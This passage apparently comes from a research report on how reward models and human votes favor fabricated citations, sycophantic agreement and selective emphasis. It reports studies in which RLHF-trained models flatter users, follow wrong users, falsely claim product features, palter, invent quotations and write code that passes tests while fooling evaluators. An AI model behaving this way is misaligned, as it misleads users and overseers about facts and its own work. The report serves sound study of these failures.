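| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure. GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict in about 15% of cases after the reference appeared, but it did so almost as often when nothing had changed.

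These figures count changed verdicts without recording which answer benefited. Ye and colleagues describe cases in which a judge openly favored an answer for its fake citation. But the prompts came from a collection that included programming and role-play, where a book reference can look out of place, so some judges may have penalized the answer for including one. Invented web addresses changed fewer verdicts than invented books or quotations. All six judges are now obsolete, and the test is mainly useful as an early demonstration that an invented reference can change a verdict.

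A later benchmark, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026), also varied whether the claims were true. It attached either a real or a fabricated citation to each true or false claim about general knowledge, science, law or medicine. It then gave the claims to seven models and used another model, which had the correct labels, to check the responses for factual errors.

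All seven models were more likely to deny a true claim when it came with a fabricated citation. The increase in error rate ranged from 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, and was 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19.6 for GPT 5.4 mini.

Khurana and colleagues attribute this to the pressure of authority. But a model that deferred to a citation would be more likely to accept the claim attached to it, and these models were less likely to. Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims in Llama, Claude and GPT, by 13.9 points for Llama and 6.5 for Claude. These three models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation, true or false. Both Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on false claims too, which fits deference better, though the largest increase was only 4.6 points.

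Suspicion would sometimes have been reasonable. The general-knowledge claims came from Wikipedia, and even their "real" citations belonged to unrelated papers in other fields. A careful reader might also doubt an everyday fact credited to a medical journal. Error rates for true claims with fabricated citations were highest in this category, reaching 77% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The grading model couldn't check whether a source existed, so it may have counted some justified doubts as errors.

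Khurana and colleagues also varied the prestige of the fictitious journals and found that, although the models reacted to the presence of a citation, the journal's prestige had no consistent effect. The experiment put citations in the models' prompts rather than in answers for them to grade, so it doesn't measure their behavior as judges. But a model whose assessment of a true claim changes when someone attaches a made-up source would be a poor judge of citations during training.

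### Paying for support

A reward model that reproduced the preferences of Search Arena's users would encourage almost any citation. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, a lead of one unit in supporting citations would multiply the odds of an answer by e<sup>2.85</sup>, or about 17, and the same lead in irrelevant citations would multiply them by about 15. Training would greatly increase both kinds and favor the supporting ones by a factor of only 1.13. A policy that found irrelevant pages much more often than supporting ones would still cite mostly irrelevant pages.

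Training on experts' votes doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reward model can't see what the experts saw. Suppose, as a simplification, that each supporting citation adds 0.155 to the score and each unsupported one subtracts 0.154, and that 80% of the citations in the training data are supporting. A reward model that can't tell them apart will learn the average:

$$0.8 \times 0.155 - 0.2 \times 0.154 \approx 0.09$$

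The reward model will give the same bonus to every plausible citation, including invented ones. That bonus, based on the average value of a citation, was fair for the answers in the training data, but it stops being fair once the policy learns to add citations to earn it.

The developer therefore has to open the sources during training. One scheme gives 1 point for a citation that supports its claim and subtracts a penalty for one that doesn't. As with the penalty for wrong answers, subtracting 3 points gives a citation a positive expected reward only when the policy assigns a probability above 75% to the source supporting the claim.

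The penalty matters because the checker makes mistakes. If it wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported citations and there is no penalty for the ones it rejects, unsupported citations still earn 0.1 points each on average. Any penalty above about 0.11 makes that average negative. But the checker wrongly accepts some kinds of bad citation more often than others, and the policy can learn which. If the checker accepts 80% of citations to pages that are on the right subject but don't support the claim, citing such pages still earns points on average with a penalty of 3.

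A policy that earns a point for each supported citation can also pad its answer with trivial, easy-to-source claims. Scoring the share of claims that are supported doesn't prevent this. An answer that supports six of its ten claims scores 60%, and adding ten trivial claims with good sources raises the score to 80%. Dropping the four unsupported claims instead raises it to 100%, even if one of them was a warning the reader needed. The developer has to decide which claims the answer should contain before scoring how well it supports them.

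Even a perfect check of support can reward a false claim. Suppose a tourist website says that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1932. An answer that gives 1931 and cites the website passes the first four checks and earns the full reward for support, while an answer that gives the right year but has no page to cite earns nothing. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind cautioned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true" in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), which introduced GopherCite, a model trained to back its answers with quotations.

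The fifth check is supposed to close this gap, but preference votes are a poor guide to which sources are reliable. After controlling for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that citing social media or community sites such as Substack was associated with winning, while citing Wikipedia was associated with losing. The effects were small (0.057 for social media, 0.061 for community sites and −0.071 for Wikipedia). The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. Those are sensible reasons to prefer another source, but they concern relevance and freshness rather than reliability. A reward model that learned this preference could favor a TikTok video over an encyclopedia article even when the question is when a bridge was built.

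A list of approved websites would help with the worst cases, but reliability depends on the claim as well as the source. A drug company's website is good evidence for the company's address and weaker evidence that its drug works.

Rewarding support is safe as long as the reward covers only whether the source backs the statement. The statement's truth needs a separate score if it can be checked. If it can't, the answer can at least attribute the claim to its source. "According to the city's tourist website, the bridge opened in 1931" is true even though the date is wrong, and a reader who needs the exact year knows where it came from and how far to trust it.

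## Agreement with the user, warranted and unwarranted

A user's stated belief is evidence, much as a cited source is, but there is usually no document to check. "I think the dose is 200 milligrams" is good evidence from the pharmacist who filled the prescription and weak evidence from someone who half remembers the label. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user more than the evidence warrants, so agreement alone does not make a reply sycophantic.

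### Tone and endorsement

People dislike sycophantic answers partly because of their tone. Suppose again that a user writes that antibiotics cure influenza. The replies below vary in warmth and in whether they endorse the belief.

| | Endorses the belief | Corrects the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "You're right that antibiotics cure influenza." | "I can see why you'd think so, but antibiotics don't cure influenza." |
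| Plain | "Antibiotics cure influenza." | "Antibiotics don't cure influenza." |

Within a column, only the tone of the claim about antibiotics changes, so a substitution test can measure how much warmth raises a reward model's score. The claim itself changes across a row. "You're right that antibiotics cure influenza" is both warm and false, so a vote for it doesn't show whether the rater liked the tone or the endorsement.

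Flattery such as "What a brilliant insight" can be added or removed without changing any claim about influenza, but it does make a claim about the user's contribution. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how often such praise is excessive. They scored the praise in each response, estimated how much the user had earned, and counted only the excess. They based the estimate on the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability, because praise that suits a five-year-old who gets a sum right would be patronizing to an engineer.

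By this measure, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's contained excessive praise. For Claude, the rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. When the researchers labeled responses by hand, Claude's rate on moral reasoning was 29.6%, so the automatic measure may overcount there. Still, it matched their labels better when it accounted for the user's ability and contribution than when it measured praise alone. Flattery is therefore partly a mixed feature too, although the claim it adds is about the user, not the subject.

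Praise and agreement also seem to be separable inside language models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a chat model's internal activations with and without each behavior to find separate directions for praise, agreement with false claims and agreement with true claims. Adding the praise direction made the model flatter users more but hardly changed how often it agreed with them. Adding the direction for agreement with false claims had little effect on praise. A developer could therefore make a model flatter users less without making it disagree with them more.

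Training for warmth is less precise. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then trained a small Llama model on the grades. After 1,000 steps, models wrongly validated users 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasized a value than when they suppressed it. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The researchers also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

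Agreeing with the user is an easy way to sound supportive, so rewarding warmth can also reward agreement. As with confidence, the remedy is to compare tone only among answers that make the same claims.

### When agreement is warranted

Whether to endorse a belief depends partly on who holds it. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a model gives A a 70% chance of being right. The user then says that the answer is B. If such users are right a share *u* of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the chance of A becomes

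$$P(A \mid \text{user says } B) = \frac{0.7(1-u)}{0.7(1-u) + 0.3u}$$

When *u* is 80%, this is 0.14/0.38, or about 37%, and the model should agree with the user. When *u* is 60%, it is 0.28/0.46, or about 61%, and the model should keep its answer. The model should switch only when *u* is above 70%, its own confidence. "You're right, it's B" can therefore be the better reply to one user and a mistake with another who wrote the same words.

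The user's opinion should also affect how confident the model sounds. With the more reliable users, B has a 63% chance of being right, which justifies "It's probably B" but not "You're absolutely right". With the less reliable users, the model should still answer A but sound less sure than before.

In the same example, a Bradley-Terry reward model that scored each option only on its chance of being right would put A ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. The user's opinion should then add ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) to B's score, which is 1.39 points for users who are right 80% of the time and 0.41 for those who are right 60% of the time, so no fixed bonus for agreement fits both groups. If raters also enjoy being agreed with, and B gains another half point as a result, the less reliable users' opinion adds 0.91 points in total. B then overtakes A despite having only a 39% chance of being right.

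*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) varied how often simulated users' suggestions were right. Four open models predicted how conversations would turn out, such as whether a negotiation would end in a deal. Suggestions that were always wrong lowered the models' accuracy by between 21 and 45 percentage points, while suggestions that were always right raised it by between 18 and 42. Interpolating between the paper's results suggests that users' suggestions would begin to help once users were right somewhere between 48% and 61% of the time, depending on the model.

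A model rarely has good information about how reliable a user is. A profile identifying the user as a pharmacist would help with a question about doses, but personal context can also increase unwarranted agreement. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before a message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Earlier conversation from a different persona also raised it, though that conversation is no evidence of this user's reliability. Their test messages contained only false, disputed or unverifiable claims, so the experiment can't show whether profiles also help models recognize when a user is right.

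### What preference votes reward

Early evidence that human votes favor agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd workers' votes, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the votes in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

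Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

Sharma and colleagues then used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of many sampled answers. The answers it picked were less truthful than those it picked when its prompt included a user explicitly asking for the truth. The reward model could evidently distinguish some true answers from pleasing ones, but its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect that ability.

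The regression held truthfulness constant, as judged by GPT-4, but it used one coefficient for agreement whether the user was right or wrong. A positive coefficient could mean that raters reward agreement in general, or that they reward it mostly when the user's claim is valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these cases by having a language model label the validity of each user's claim and how far each answer validated it. In two checks, the model's labels matched people's on about 92% and 93% of examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more validating one than the less validating one.

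| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits hh-rlhf and Community Alignment, a dataset of votes from five countries, fairly well. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the largest margin in the table is for invalid moral claims on that site. Chatbot Arena voters are users judging replies to their own messages, whereas hh-rlhf's crowd workers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. People may like a correction less when the mistaken belief is their own, but the datasets also differ in many other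 ways.

Even if a dataset rewards agreement mostly when users are right, the reward model may learn to favor agreement without checking the user's claim, just as it can learn to favor citations without checking them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data for whether users' claims are valid, then reweighting the data before training.

LLM judges can favor agreement more strongly than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues took questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, and rewrote the answers to be more sycophantic. LLM judges preferred the rewrites about 75–85% of the time and people about half the time, while reward models' preferences were close to people's. However, the study's sample rewrite both praises the user's "insightful question" and endorses its framing, so the result doesn't show which of the two the judges favored.

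### Reward models and mistaken users

Fein and colleagues tested agreement on questions with known answers. They used two terms from Fanous and colleagues: regressive sycophancy, in which a model follows the user to a wrong answer, and progressive sycophancy, in which it follows the user to a right one. The second term can be confusing, because a model often should follow a user who is right.

The researchers added a suggested answer to each question and recorded how often each reward model favored it. They kept only questions on which the model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so favoring a wrong suggestion meant changing a correct ranking to an incorrect one.

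| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Either column alone would be misleading, because AllenAI-Llama-8B rewards agreement with users who are right more often than any other model does, but it also rewards agreement with most users who are wrong. Skywork-Qwen-8B distinguishes the two groups best, and DeBERTa doesn't distinguish them at all.

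Some errors in the table are not due to deference. When the user suggested the correct answer, Skywork-Llama-8B rejected it in about 11% of cases, although it had scored that answer highest without the suggestion. Adding a sentence to the prompt apparently changed the scores in ways unrelated to deference.

The filter also doesn't show that a reward model can reliably identify the right answer, since it can be right by chance. This matters most for DeBERTa, which did no better than chance in the tests of hedging. There is good reason for a model to give weight to the user's view when it can't tell which answer is right. The newer models are much more accurate, so their agreement with wrong users is harder to justify.

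Fein and colleagues then tried a linear correction, which removes the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. The table gives unweighted averages over their four datasets. Here the users who are right are correcting the reward model, which got these questions wrong on its own.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user, before → after | Accepts a right user's correction, before → after |
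|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

After the correction, every model lost more helpful than harmful agreement on average. None of the 20 pairings of model and dataset showed both a drop in harmful agreement and a rise in helpful agreement. On the mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B became more likely to agree with a user who was wrong (from 75.6% to 88.7%) and far less likely to accept a correct suggestion (from 96.3% to 27.6%).

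Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals in the reward models' activations. This is unsurprising, because they built the correction from examples that contrast agreeing with disagreeing. The direction therefore reflects whether an answer matches the user's suggestion, right or wrong, and removing it reduces the influence of every user's opinion.

A more selective correction might be possible. In the chat model that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied in 2025, agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones had nearly the same direction in the early layers but nearly perpendicular directions by layer 25. The directions moved somewhat closer again in later layers, and Fein and colleagues worked with the final layer of their reward models. The chat model could also already answer the experiment's questions correctly, so the separation may partly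 reflect information it had about which claims were true. A reward model lacks that information for questions it can't answer.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a widely used model, because the update made it too agreeable. The company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). It began restoring the previous version the next day.

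In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that in some cases the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse.

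This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company didn't say what the primary signal measured or publish tests that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs ratings' share of the blame is unknown. The explanation is plausible, though, because the person rating a response is often the person whose belief it confirms or disputes, as on Chatbot Arena.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users by looking at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. An update trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings would probably do well on such a test. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but the company released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

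According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, but it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Removing compliments from its answers would have changed their tone without fixing the other problems.

### Rewards that ignore agreement

One response to these failures is to make a model give the same answer whatever the user believes. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief. Under this definition, a model that agrees with a user isn't sycophantic if it would have given the same answer anyway. A developer could test for such changes without an answer key by asking each question with and without the user's opinion, and then penalize every difference.

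The definition also counts warranted changes of answer as sycophancy. In the earlier example, a model improves its answer when it switches from A to B because a reliable user said B. The table shows how often three strategies would be right if the model had a 70% chance of being right on its own.

| Strategy | Users right 60% of the time | Users right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the user's opinion | 70% | 70% |
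| Always side with the user | 60% | 80% |
| Weigh the opinion by the user's reliability | 70% | 80% |

A model that ignores users loses nothing with the less reliable group and ten points with the more reliable one. The loss disappears when the model is almost certain, as it should be about antibiotics and influenza. It is largest for facts the user is better placed to know. For example, a model would be useless if it didn't revise its diagnosis after a user said that an error message appeared only after an update.

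A model can learn to use the user's opinion even when its reward doesn't depend on agreement. If the developer has an answer key and rewards only correct answers, agreeing adds no reward. But when a reliable user says B, answering B has an expected reward of 0.63 and answering A only 0.37, so the model still learns to take the opinion into account. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead propose penalizing agreement, by training reward models on pairs in which the version with added agreement always loses. That may work for empty flattery, but when the agreement confirms a correct belief, the reward model learns to score a true statement lower.

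Without an answer key, the reward model has to estimate which answer is true, and the user's opinion is part of the evidence. The model should weigh that opinion in proportion to the user's reliability, but this is difficult to learn from votes that also reflect how much people enjoy being agreed with. Developers can at least test any correction for this bias on cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong.

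## Selective emphasis: true statements that leave a false impression

An answer can mislead even when every sentence is accurate and its sources support it. This is called paltering, and it works because readers' conclusions also depend on which facts the answer leaves out, what order the rest come in and how much space each one gets.

### One set of facts, three summaries

Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner asks a language model about a tablet for knee pain. In this invented example, the tablet relieves pain in 60 of 100 people, compared with 40 of 100 on a placebo, and patients take it once a day. It can cause mild nausea, and each year 4 in 100 people who combine it with a blood thinner have a serious bleed.

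| Version | Summary |
|---|---|
| Risk first | If you take this tablet with a blood thinner, you have a 4 in 100 chance of a serious bleed each year. It can also cause mild nausea. It relieves knee pain in 60 of 100 people, compared with 40 of 100 on a placebo, and you take it once a day. |
| Benefit first | You take this tablet just once a day, and it relieves knee pain in 60 of 100 people, compared with 40 of 100 on a placebo. That is 20 more people in every 100 with relief from pain. It can cause mild nausea and, with a blood thinner, a serious bleed in 4 of 100 people a year. |
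| Risk omitted | You take this tablet just once a day, and it relieves knee pain in 60 of 100 people, compared with 40 of 100 on a placebo. That is 20 more people in every 100 with relief from pain. It can cause mild nausea. |

The risk-first and benefit-first versions contain the same four facts. Benefits take up 46% of the words in the risk-first version and 66% in the benefit-first one, which repeats the point about pain relief. The benefit-first version also mentions the bleed last, in the same sentence as mild nausea, as if the two were comparable. A careful reader can still find the risk there, but not in the version that omits the bleed, which is the fact most likely to change this reader's decision.

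Checking each claim separately would not distinguish the three summaries. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) describes FActScore, a common method that splits a text into small claims and calculates the share that a reliable source supports. All three summaries would score 100% because the method doesn't check for omissions, such as the missing risk, or consider the arrangement of claims, which makes the benefit-first version misleading.

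Some researchers exclude omission on purpose. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) instructs a judge model to test each claim separately and never to count an omission or a true statement as a false claim. That makes sense in a study of lying, but a developer who used the same instructions to reward honesty would give all three summaries full marks.

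### Fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) defines an output as deceptive if it systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whether or not the model was pursuing a goal. It distinguishes three mechanisms. Fabrication produces false content. Omission leaves out relevant true information. Pragmatic distortion misleads with technically true statements, through framing, selective emphasis or what the wording implies. The summary that leaves out the bleed is an omission, and the one that puts the benefit first is a pragmatic distortion.

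Fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion also apply to other mixed features, such as citations and confidence. Inventing a reference is fabrication, while quoting a real one out of context is pragmatic distortion. When expressing confidence, a model can fabricate certainty, fail to mention a gap in its knowledge, or distort by hedging in a way that understates its uncertainty.

Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception and found that all 50 tested fabrication but only nine tested omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none made it a main focus. These gaps exist because someone has to specify what the answer should have included to test for omission, and judge what readers would infer to test for pragmatic distortion.

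JANUS, a benchmark that appeared two months later, deals with both problems by fixing the facts in advance. Each of its 160 scenarios describes a person facing a decision and an institution that wants a particular outcome, such as a university that wants to enroll more students. The model receives six facts, three that favor the institution's goal and three that count against it. It writes one summary under neutral instructions and another in the role of an employee of the institution. The instructions for the employee role state the goal but don't tell the model to mislead anyone.

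Giannouris and colleagues tested 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4. Even with the institutional goal, the summaries contained 98.9% of the favorable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones, so a check for missing facts would have found almost nothing wrong. But a favorable fact became about 11 percentage points more likely to come before an adverse one, averaged over the models, and the change was statistically significant for 11 of the 12. The wording also became more favorable in all 12; for example, a maximum cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900".

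These models slanted their summaries because their instructions gave them a goal. This does not establish whether training on human preferences produces a similar slant without such instructions.

### Paltering after training on human feedback

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how misleading language changed after RLHF. They took the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth, and they looked for four forms of it:

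- Empty rhetoric is fluent, persuasive language without substance, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- Paltering covers cases such as a salesperson mentioning a fund's strong past returns but omitting its high risks.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

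An LLM judge, o3-mini, decided whether each response contained each form. Its instructions defined paltering as technically true statements that intentionally omit key context, so the label combines omission and pragmatic distortion. The instructions also listed "might" and "could" among the signs of weasel words, so the judge may have marked some justified hedges as misleading.

The main test, Marketplace, simulates an online shop. A customer chooses among three products and sees only their prices, while the assistant has all or part of a list of the products' features. Liang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. They repeated the comparison on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants give advice or recommend products, and on a set of political questions. The table shows the reported increases.

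| Form | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. Its charts show the share of responses that contain each form, so percentage points seem more likely. If 20% of responses had contained paltering before training, a rise of 57.8 points would take the share to about 78%, while a relative rise of 57.8% would take it to about 32%.

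In one of the paper's examples of what the judge checked for, a customer asks for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The assistant's information lists a HEPA filter for the $363 and $302 models but doesn't specify the filter type for the $268 model. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly recommended the $302 model. Afterwards, it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", praised its bagless design and never mentioned that its filter type was unknown. It also called the vacuum popular with customers, which its information didn't support, so even this example doesn't consist entirely of true statements.

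Marketplace also produced many plain falsehoods. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the Llama 3 model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% of the time afterwards. The experiment therefore can't show how a model would behave if a fact-checker caught every false claim. Such a model might palter more, because it could oversell a product only by using true statements.

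Paltering also seems to have become more harmful to shoppers after RLHF. Liang and colleagues used a regression to relate the four labels to the value of the choices evaluators made after talking to the assistant. With the other labels held fixed, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on the study's scale before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards. The loss for unverified claims hardly changed (0.58 and 0.53), and the small loss for weasel words disappeared. But the assistant may palter mostly when the product is a poor match for the customer, and the poor match would then account for some of the loss.

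### How reliable the labels were

The labels for paltering are weak evidence by themselves. In a check on 30 BullshitEval scenarios, ten people judged each response for paltering. Their agreement was 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LLM judge matched the majority 70% of the time. It matched every time when at least 80% of the people agreed, but there may have been few such cases, given the low overall agreement.

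In a second study, participants agreed with the LLM judge's verdicts on paltering in 92% of individual judgments. But they had read the judge's reasoning first, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it probably influenced them.

The disagreement may arise partly because people in the first study read only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the background facts that some assistants had received. Readers of the knee-pain summary that omits the bleed would likewise be unable to tell that anything was missing unless they already knew about the drug.

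Noisy labels can still reveal a change, as long as the noise stays the same. If the judge detects a share *s* of the responses that palter and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that don't, then

$$\text{measured rise} = (s - f) \times \text{true rise}$$

Random errors therefore make a rise look smaller than it is. But if the judge detected 70% of paltering and wrongly flagged 30% of other responses, a measured rise of 57.8 points would require a true rise of about 145 points, which is impossible. So if the figure is in percentage points, either the judge must have been more accurate on Marketplace than this, or its errors must have changed after RLHF, perhaps because it mistook an enthusiastic tone for paltering. Neither human study included Marketplace responses, so it is hard to tell which. The direction of the change is more credible than its size, since all four forms increased in all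 three tests.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

An earlier experiment, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), compared people's approval of answers with whether the answers were correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a small Llama model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and to argue for its choice. They trained it once with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model built for the task. They rewarded a separate coding model for passing the two simplest tests for each programming problem.

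They then sampled 250 questions for each task and hired 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 programming students to judge the code. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each story question, with the story (about 5,000 tokens) available to read, and ten minutes for each program. Approval rose in every setting, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns show how often people approved wrong outputs.

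| Setting | Rise in approval, points | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Selected evidence was one of several causes. In one story, robots govern Earth, but both the original and the trained model argued that an alien race did and picked passages from the story as support. An evaluator rejected the original model's passage as irrelevant but accepted the trained model's selection as the evidence needed. In other cases the trained model invented quotations, or argued more consistently for a wrong answer than the original had. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. Wen and colleagues didn't count how often each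 tactic occurred, so the share due to selective quotation is unknown.

They also trained models with true correctness as the reward and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. People's approval of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. For the story questions, the reward covered only the choice of answer, so training didn't encourage better arguments, and many evaluators said they were unsure. A developer who tracked only approval would have preferred the models that hadn't become more accurate.

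Later work has challenged how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the policy saw only a short opening extract of each story during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these extracts didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models saw none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

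Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories, a newer Llama model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in their rerun of the original setup. Access to the story therefore explains much of the gain in accuracy, but the change of model or prompt also affected the result. They reran only the story task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their result undermines the claim that standard RLHF had this effect, but it doesn't show how convincing people would find the corrected model's wrong answers.

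Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Marketplace supports this under different conditions. Its assistant made false claims even when its information contradicted them, so missing information on the policy's side can't explain those claims. In both experiments, however, the reward came from a source that had no access to the relevant facts. A reward model that scores a medical summary without the underlying evidence has the same limitation, and it can't penalize omissions that only the evidence would reveal.

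### Testing what readers conclude

One way to score emphasis is to measure its effect on readers. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context warrant, even if every statement is true. To estimate this gap for the knee-pain tablet, a researcher could show one group all the facts and another only a summary, then ask both to estimate their risk of a serious bleed and decide whether to take the tablet. A good summary would lead to roughly the same estimates and decisions as all the facts.

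This test can detect a misleading order as well as an omission, and it doesn't require a theory of how emphasis works. Band and colleagues apply the same principle when they use forecasts to score calibration. Giannouris and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alessa and colleagues in which summaries written by language models changed people's decisions, partly because early information had more influence.

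But this test depends on which questions the researcher chooses. If they cover only pain relief and convenience, readers of the summary that omits the bleed will answer every question correctly. A policy trained on those questions would learn to leave the bleed out, since mentioning it would not increase its reward. The test can detect the omission only if the researcher already knows that the bleed matters and asks about it.

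Training also requires far more readings than people could provide, so a developer would probably use language models as readers. *MisleadQA* (2026) suggests that the choice of model would strongly affect the score. It tested six models on questions they had answered correctly without help, this time with an added true statement that didn't apply to the case. The addition led the models to the wrong answer on 29% of items on average, but the rate was between 16% and 26% for five models and 73% for OLMo-2-13B.

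A model would miss summaries that fool people if it is rarely misled itself, and would penalize harmless ones if it is easily misled. A developer would have to compare the model's conclusions with those of the intended readers. Even then, a pharmacist and a patient could draw different conclusions from the same summary.

### Checking for the facts that matter

The alternative is to list the facts that should affect the decision and check that the answer includes them. Each fact should be weighted by how much it would change the reader's decision, because a simple count would give the knee-pain summary 75% for including three of the four facts, even though it omits the bleed. The weights below are illustrative.

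| Fact | Weight for a reader who takes a blood thinner | Weight for a reader who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from pain | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Taken once a day | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Mild nausea | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Serious bleed with a blood thinner | 0.70 | 0 |

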